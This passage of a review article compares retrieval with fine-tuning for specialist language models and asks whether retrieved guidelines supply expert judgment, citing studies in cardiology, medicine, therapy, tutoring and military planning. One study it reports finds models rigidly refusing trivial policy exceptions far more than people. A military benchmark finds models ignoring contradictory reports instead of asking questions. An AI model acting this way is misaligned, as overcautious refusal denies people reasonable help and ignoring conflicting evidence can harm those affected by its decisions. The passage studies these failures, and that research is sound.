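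The multiple-choice gain is stronger evidence that the model learned about the field. Supervised fine-tuning alone brought it to 80.26%, about level with retrieval. Continued pre-training on the military texts before fine-tuning raised this to 85.09%, a gain of 50 right answers, or about three standard errors.

Park and colleagues limited forgetting by mixing general examples into the training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model averaged 61.7 on six general tests with these examples and 56.0 without them. The finished model averaged 64.7, slightly above Qwen3-8B's 63.5, but it scored lower on following instructions, at 71.0 against 76.3.

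GPT-5, with neither retrieval nor defence training, scored 72.29 on the open questions and 92.18% on multiple choice. It had also helped filter the test questions, which may have favoured it. Still, an organisation that can use a larger model may gain more by doing so than by applying retrieval or defence training to a small one.

### ECG-LLM: what the cardiologist saw

Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025), in *ECG-LLM*, compared retrieval with fine-tuning on electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity. They fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on question-and-answer pairs that another Llama model had written from the specialist literature. The retrieval versions searched the same literature and received five passages per question. The study also included Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a general-purpose comparison.

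The table shows each system's accuracy on 534 expert-checked multiple-choice questions, its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with reference answers, and its rank in a cardiologist's ratings. Tied systems share a rank.

| System | Multiple choice | Word overlap | Cardiologist's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 0.29 | 5.5 |
| 8B with retrieval | 85.0% | 0.28 | 1 |
| 8B fine-tuned | 84.3% | 0.36 | 5.5 |
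| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.5% | 0.32 | 3 |
| 70B with retrieval | 86.5% | 0.22 | 1 |
| 70B fine-tuned | 88.2% | 0.38 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 81.7% | 0.30 | 1 |

Retrieval and fine-tuning scored nearly the same on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning scored much higher on word overlap, but that measure rewards answers phrased like the training data. Retrieval scored below even the unmodified models on word overlap, although the cardiologist rated the retrieval systems' answers as highly as Claude's.

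The cardiologist wrote 50 new questions. Claude and the 8B model with retrieval answered all ten factual questions correctly, and the 70B model with retrieval gave one incomplete answer. The other 40 questions asked for lists or for relationships between findings. On these, the fine-tuned models gave completely wrong answers more often than the models they were built from, and the 8B model with retrieval matched the unmodified 70B model.

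A likely reason is that the automatic tests used questions similar in form to the training data, unlike the cardiologist's questions. Fine-tuning had improved the models mainly on questions of that form. Retrieval did not depend on the form of the question, and its index held the relevant literature. Small differences in rank mean little with one cardiologist and 50 questions, but the contrast with the automatic scores is a good reason to have experts write their own test questions.

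### Combining the two

The evidence is mixed on whether combining further training with retrieval works best, as it should if training improves how a model reads and retrieval improves what it reads. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested Google's Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a version trained on medical material, with and without retrieval on 1,273 medical exam questions.

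| Model | No retrieval | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Medical training added 6.8 points, and retrieval made no significant difference to either model. The small net effect hides a lot of change. Retrieval corrected 156 of Gemma's wrong answers and spoiled 145 of its right ones. McNemar's test compares two such counts, b and c:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

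For Gemma this is 10²/301, or 0.33, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The passages clearly influenced the answers, but they made almost as many worse as they improved.

The collection may be the cause. Its explanations came from a different medical exam, and Buskila describes them as broad but not authoritative. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested retrieval from textbooks on questions from the same American exam and found that it improved performance significantly. It also found that medically specialised models used the retrieved passages better than general models did.

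*ChipLingo* (2026), on models for chip-design software, reports that training in a field can also noticeably weaken a model's ability to use retrieved text. One way to avoid this is to train the model specifically to read retrieved text. After finding little benefit from retrieval in medicine, Nourbakhsh and colleagues recommend training models to integrate evidence. Builders can also leave the answering model frozen and train only the query rewriter or the evidence filter.

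### Matching the method to the gap

Retrieval is a better choice than further training for facts that a document states, especially facts that change. It can help even when the fact was in the model's training data, because it also makes up for poor recall. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and let them retrieve either new documents or documents from their training data. Retrieving the training documents provided 72% to 92% of the benefit of retrieving new ones.

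Further training works better than retrieval when the model needs a skill or pattern that no single passage contains, such as the field's vocabulary, a required format or the habit of abstaining. The results on Chinese criminal cases are consistent with this, since fine-tuning was barely better than GLARE's retrieval at choosing the charge but much better at predicting the prison term. Sentencing patterns are spread over thousands of judgments, and five similar cases can show only a little of them.

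These conclusions rest mostly on small models, and the balance between retrieval and further training could shift either way with larger ones. A large model already stores more knowledge, so both methods have less to add. It may also process several passages more reliably, which would favour retrieval. Singh and colleagues tested models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and found that the effect of size depended on the measure. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most for the smaller models, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests most for the larger ones. Their largest model was still smaller than Buskila's.

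The largest model fine-tuned in any of these comparisons was Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024. With that model, fine-tuning scored 1.7 points higher than retrieval on the expert-checked multiple-choice questions, a difference that could be due to chance, and the cardiologist preferred retrieval. A hospital choosing between the two methods for a 2026 flagship model would have to run its own comparison.

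## What retrieval leaves out: expert judgment

The fifth premise is that a true, supported answer leads to a good decision. Most of the tests so far can't show whether this is true, because they measured answers to questions someone else had framed. A doctor seeing a patient or a prosecutor reading a case file must first work out what to ask.

### The parts of expert judgment

Judgment involves at least five abilities. The table shows how a doctor uses each one when deciding whether to give a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug.

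| Ability | In the stroke case | What a passage can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing which facts matter | A relative mentions "heart pills", which turn out to be blood thinners | A list of facts to look for |
| Choosing among rules that seem to apply | One guideline favours treatment, another warns against it for patients on blood thinners | Both rules, and sometimes a rule about which prevails |
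| Seeing an exception | The time limit for treatment passed two minutes ago | The exceptions that the guideline's writers foresaw |
| Weighing risks | The drug may restore speech or cause a fatal bleed | Average rates, but not what this patient fears most |
| Knowing when to ask or defer | Nobody has said when the symptoms began | General advice on when to call a specialist |

A retrieved passage helps in every row of the table, but someone still has to apply the general text to the particular patient or case. In most of Athena's remaining errors on criminal charges, the right charge was already in the prompt, but Athena failed to match it to the facts.

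Exceptions are difficult because rules seldom list them all. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) put a written policy in the prompt, much as a retrieval system would, and asked 13 models and 303 people whether to depart from it. In one scenario, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and has set a $10 limit, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the people, 92.3% would buy it, while the models nearly always refused. People also considered the size of the breach. Most approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside a shop's delivery area, but 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it. Across 60 combinations of scenario and severity, OpenAI's models were significantly stricter than people in all 60 and Google's in 48.

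Asking the models to apply an ethical theory did not help, and asking them to reason step by step helped only a little. Fine-tuning on people's explanations worked much better. With 50 examples, OpenAI's models made more human-like decisions even in unrelated scenarios. So training can teach models some of this ability, but the method that worked was fine-tuning, which changes their weights.

However, the participants were not experts, and the majority was not always right. For example, 79.1% of them would pay welfare benefits to a family earning one dollar over the limit, which an official may have no power to do. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the study did not test retrieving guidance on when to make exceptions.

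Models also weigh risks differently from doctors. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), most models were about as accurate as physicians at basic decisions about patients' care, but most also recommended unnecessary care more often. A guideline can list the warning signs of an emergency without specifying how many unnecessary visits are acceptable to catch one emergency in time.

### The right guideline and the wrong decision

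Written Exposure Therapy is a brief treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients write about their trauma and therapists follow a manual. Suppose a patient stops writing early in the first session and hands over an account that skips the worst moment. The therapist asks an assistant whether to give feedback. The assistant's search finds the correct guidance, which is that therapists typically give no specific feedback on the writing at this stage but can comment on side matters such as how long the patient wrote.

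The assistant replies that some feedback is allowed and suggests gently telling the patient that the account leaves out the worst moment. The passage does allow some feedback, but the suggestion wrongly treats permission to mention the time as permission to discuss the content. The therapist should mention the early stop without bringing up the omission. A better search would not have helped, because the right passage was already in the prompt.

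The patient is invented, but many models made this kind of mistake when Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues tested them in *CARE-RAG* (2025). The researchers wrote 33 questions about the therapy (18 multiple-choice, 10 yes-or-no and 5 open) that required no, light or heavy reasoning. Each model answered every question three times, once with relevant guideline passages, once with relevant passages mixed with distracting ones, and once with plausible but wrong passages. Another language model rated from 0 to 1 how well the passages supported each model's reasoning.

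| Model | Multiple choice | Yes or no | Support for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 90% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 80% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 70% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 22% | 0% | 0.88 |

Of the 18 models in the results, 13 answered every multiple-choice question correctly, but none scored above 90% on the yes-or-no questions. The support ratings are a poor guide to whether an answer was right. The DeepSeek model got every yes-or-no question wrong and still had one of the highest ratings, although a problem with its answer format could explain such a low score.

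A psychologist certified in the therapy and a psychiatrist reviewed the answers. They found that no model got every reasoning question right, though some got every control question right. The mistakes were about grey areas in how to deliver the therapy, such as feedback in the first session. They added that a model could get the feedback question wrong on a test and still give a patient appropriate feedback.

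CARE-RAG usefully demonstrates the problem but measures it poorly. Potluri and colleagues report no separate scores for the three kinds of passage or the three levels of reasoning, so their figures don't show how much either mattered. Each of the 10 yes-or-no questions is worth 10 percentage points, and some published scores, such as 87.5%, are impossible whether each question was asked once or three times. The result still contrasts with the oral-cancer study, in which giving DeepSeek the correct section removed nearly all its errors. Most questions in that study asked what the guideline said, which requires much less interpretation.

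### The argument from unwritten knowledge

The manual at least existed. Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, argue that retrieval fails altogether when nobody has written the necessary knowledge down. Their argument has four premises:

1. Retrieval can supply only what somebody has recorded.
2. Some important decisions depend on knowledge that exists only in experts' minds.
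3. A model that lacks this knowledge makes up a decision rule instead of admitting the gap.
4. The made-up rule can differ enough from the expert's to produce bad decisions.

They conclude that a builder should get the rule from the expert and give it to the model. Their first premise is true almost by definition, and their second is plausible. Their main example is a research team deciding whether to apply for a grant, where no document records how well the team gets on with the funder's staff or how much spare time it really has.

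The third premise has less support. Kovalerchuk and Fegley asked one chatbot, Perplexity, how to combine the answers to a set of questions about the application. It offered three options, including a majority vote and a weighted score, but had no information about which one matched the team's thinking. They call any rule proposed without the team's criteria a hallucination. But Perplexity didn't present any of the three as the team's own, and it could also have asked for the criteria.

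The comparison for the fourth premise uses invented rules. In the smaller version, a proposal has five yes-or-no features, which give 2⁵ = 32 combinations: a new idea, a familiar topic, collaborators, a qualified team and past success. A bold team applies whenever it has a new idea and at least one other feature, which covers 15 combinations. The model's approximation is stricter. It requires a new idea, a qualified team and at least two of the other three features, which covers only 4 of those 15. The model therefore gets 11 of the 32 combinations wrong (34%), but all 11 are among the 15 in which the team would apply, so its error rate on those is 73%.

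With 20 features, an overall error rate of 0.76% hides the loss of 97.3% of good opportunities. But the 97.3% follows from how the rules were built. The stricter rule has five more mandatory features than the bold one, and five extra yes-or-no requirements alone cut the approved combinations to 1/32, or about 3%. The calculation also treats all of the roughly one million combinations as equally common. It shows that a wrong guess could be disastrous, but not how often models guess wrong.

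The other two case studies support the argument less strongly. One concerns cybersecurity and takes its rule from a published American standard, which sets a system's risk level at the highest of its component risks. A search could find that rule, although staff would still have to judge the risks to their own organization. The third reviews older studies of medical diagnosis and has no new data. None of the three compares a language model's real decisions with and without the expert's rule.

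The medical studies do show how to get a rule out of an expert. The method is to word the factors so that improving one never makes the decision worse. If a team would apply with a new idea but too few staff, it would also apply with enough staff, so nobody has to ask about the second case. One radiologist established two rules about mammograms by answering fewer than 40 questions in under an hour. Asking about every combination would have taken 4,096 questions. But the rules matched the radiologist's own diagnoses in only 18 of 30 test cases. The other 12 depended on features that the questions had left out, so the rules recorded only part of the radiologist's judgment.

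### Finding expertise in what experts do

Experts also leave traces of their knowledge in their work, and those traces can be searched even if the experts never explained themselves. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. GPT-4o read 320 conversations in which a child makes a mistake and both a novice and an expert tutor write a reply, then wrote out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. The comparison was a three-step guide that earlier researchers had made from interviews with four expert tutors.

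The researchers then gave novice tutors one of several guides, or none, and had them reply to new mistakes. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table shows how far the novices' average fell below the experts' for three of the five groups.

| Guidance | Gap to experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 points |
| The experts' own explanation | 0.43 points |
| Steps that GPT-4o drew from the conversations | −0.09 points |

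GPT-4o's steps closed the gap, and their advantage over the experts' own explanation was statistically significant. GPT-4o itself also wrote higher-rated replies with these steps than with the experts' guide. The results were similar in a retrieval version, where GPT-4o searched all 420 available conversations to write the steps instead of reading 320 in its prompt. The main findings also held for newer Claude models, but the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku did not improve with the steps.

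These results disprove the idea that retrieval can never reach knowledge experts haven't put into words. They are weaker evidence that the model captured what makes the tutors expert. Most of the novices' extra gain was in caring, and GPT-4o's steps included acknowledging the child's effort and ending with encouragement. The difference in usefulness was not significant, and nobody measured whether the children learned more. The reported differences also imply that the experts' real replies scored only 0.04 points higher than GPT-4o's replies with no guidance, on a scale that also rated how human they sounded. Either GPT-4o was already almost as good as the experts or the scale didn't measure much of what the experts do well.

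The method needs many recorded decisions by good practitioners. Courts publish their decisions, so past cases could help GLARE choose between charges. Hospital records show what doctors did, but may not show the options they rejected or the worried look that prompted an extra test.

### Letting expertise guide the search

A builder can also use expertise to decide where to search. In *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering*, Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2025) observed that ambulance staff first identify the kind of problem, such as an injury or a blocked airway. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict each exam question's subject area and certification level. Their system searched only teaching materials and patient records from that area, and added the predicted area and level to the prompt. They did not fine-tune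 the answering model, Qwen3-4B.

| System | Public questions | Private questions |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 72.4% | 70.6% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| Ordinary retrieval with expert-guided prompt | 79.6% | 76.8% |
| Expert-guided search and prompt, predicted labels | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Expert-guided search and prompt, correct labels | 82.2% | 80.5% |

The headline gain of 4.59 points over ordinary retrieval is an average for the last row, where people had supplied the correct labels. A working system would have to use the classifier's predictions, and with those the gain was 3.44 points, which is still a worthwhile improvement from a fairly simple piece of expertise.

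Ge and colleagues also report that their larger system, built on Qwen3-32B, passed simulated certification exams at all four levels. But the same model passed all four without retrieval or expert guidance, so the guidance raised most of its scores but wasn't needed to pass. All the questions were multiple-choice. The examiners had already selected the relevant facts and listed the possible actions, so the exams left out much of what a paramedic has to judge at the scene.

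### Do newer models already have the judgment?

Another reply is that stronger models already judge well and need retrieval only for missing facts. Several comparisons from September 2026 support the first claim. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study centred on the clinical product Doctorina, Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 out of 100 for choosing diagnostic tests in primary care and 86.6 for initial treatment, while physicians scored 66.9 and 61.2. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five senior experts graded anonymised reports on 60 real cases, and the leading general-purpose models outscored the 60 practising physicians.

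Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative study on retrieval, *First, do NOHARM*. They used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, so the notes still had their original gaps and irrelevant details. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Four clinical tools that use retrieval had the lowest error rates, below those of the best general models.

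This is good evidence that products with retrieval can give sound advice on real cases. It doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the clinical tools may differ from the general models in many other ways. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. An answer with such an omission can satisfy the fourth premise and still lead to a harmful decision. All the models also did worse when physicians made changes to a case that should not have affected the advice, which suggests that they had trouble telling which facts mattered. The drop was smaller for the clinical tools than for the general models.

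Good advice also improves a decision only if the decision-maker uses it. In a randomised part of the study, 101 general physicians wrote plans with and without AI. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those using conventional resources, but they often left out valuable suggestions it had made and still scored below many AI systems working alone.

In all these studies, the models worked from a case that someone had already written up. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models with parts of the write-up missing. They gave nine models 136 military scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and scored the decisions from 0 to 1 on targets, forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with the full text, 0.74 with 40% of it removed and 0.52 with 60% removed. When conflicting reports replaced 40% of the information, its score fell to 0.48.

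A fall is unsurprising when the facts needed for a good decision have been removed, and the study had no human comparison to show how an officer would have done. The models' behaviour is more relevant. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the models did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. When the text still gave troop numbers but no longer mentioned terrain or nearby civilians, the models often just compared the numbers. Given contradictory reports, they tended to pick one and ignore the other.

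The scoring may have encouraged this, since it awarded points for choosing targets and allocating forces but none for asking a question. Three language models graded the answers using criteria written by military law experts, and two of those models were also among the strongest contestants. The study did not test retrieval, but it identifies a gap that searching manuals can't fill, because a manual doesn't record whether civilians are in a particular village today.

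### How to test judgment separately

A test of judgment has to remove differences in knowledge. The tester gives the model the correct passages, checks that it can state the rules in them, and then asks for a decision on a realistic case. Several experts decide the same case with the same passages. Let D₀ be the model's agreement with the experts without passages, Dₚ its agreement with them, and E the experts' agreement with one another. Then

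gain from knowledge = Dₚ − D₀

remaining gap = E − Dₚ

Suppose a model agrees with the experts 60% of the time on its own and 75% of the time when given the passages, while the experts agree with one another 85% of the time. The passages raise the model's agreement by 15 points but leave it 10 points below the experts' agreement with one another. If the model stated the rules correctly in the cases it got wrong, the remaining gap is probably due to judgment, and a better search won't close it.

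The calculation is unreliable when experts disagree. In a hypothetical panel of five prosecutors, three call the hard tug at the handbag robbery and two call it the lesser offence of snatching. Each prosecutor in the majority agrees with two of four colleagues, and each in the minority agrees with one of four, so the average agreement is 40%. A model that picks robbery agrees with three of the five, or 60%. A model could therefore outscore the average expert on contested cases by always guessing the most popular answer, without any insight into the cases.

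*Fair Like Us?* (2026) compared how people and models share out resources. Models agreed with people most where people already agreed with one another, and fine-tuning taught the models to copy the most common answer. A single average would mostly reflect these easy cases, so the study recommends reporting agreement separately for cases with and without a human consensus.

For contested cases, experts can grade the reasons as well as the choice. *AcuityBench* (2026) includes a review of 20 highly ambiguous cases about how urgently a patient needs care. The reviewing physician agreed with GPT-5.4's choice in 10 cases and with the middle choice of an expert panel in only 6. Yet the physician rated GPT-5.4's explanation of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in all 20. One reviewer and 20 cases can't establish how good the model is, but the method shows whether a model missed the difficulty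 in a case or identified it and chose a different level of urgency.

Supplying a missing fact resolves some disagreements. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians grading chatbot answers disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context. They disagreed in only 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, about the same as the 13.2% in cases with no uncertainty. A good test should therefore include cases with a decisive fact removed and give credit for asking about it. For example, if the file doesn't record when a stroke began, a good doctor would ask that first, but a marking scheme that accepts only "treat" or "don't treat" would penalise a model for asking.
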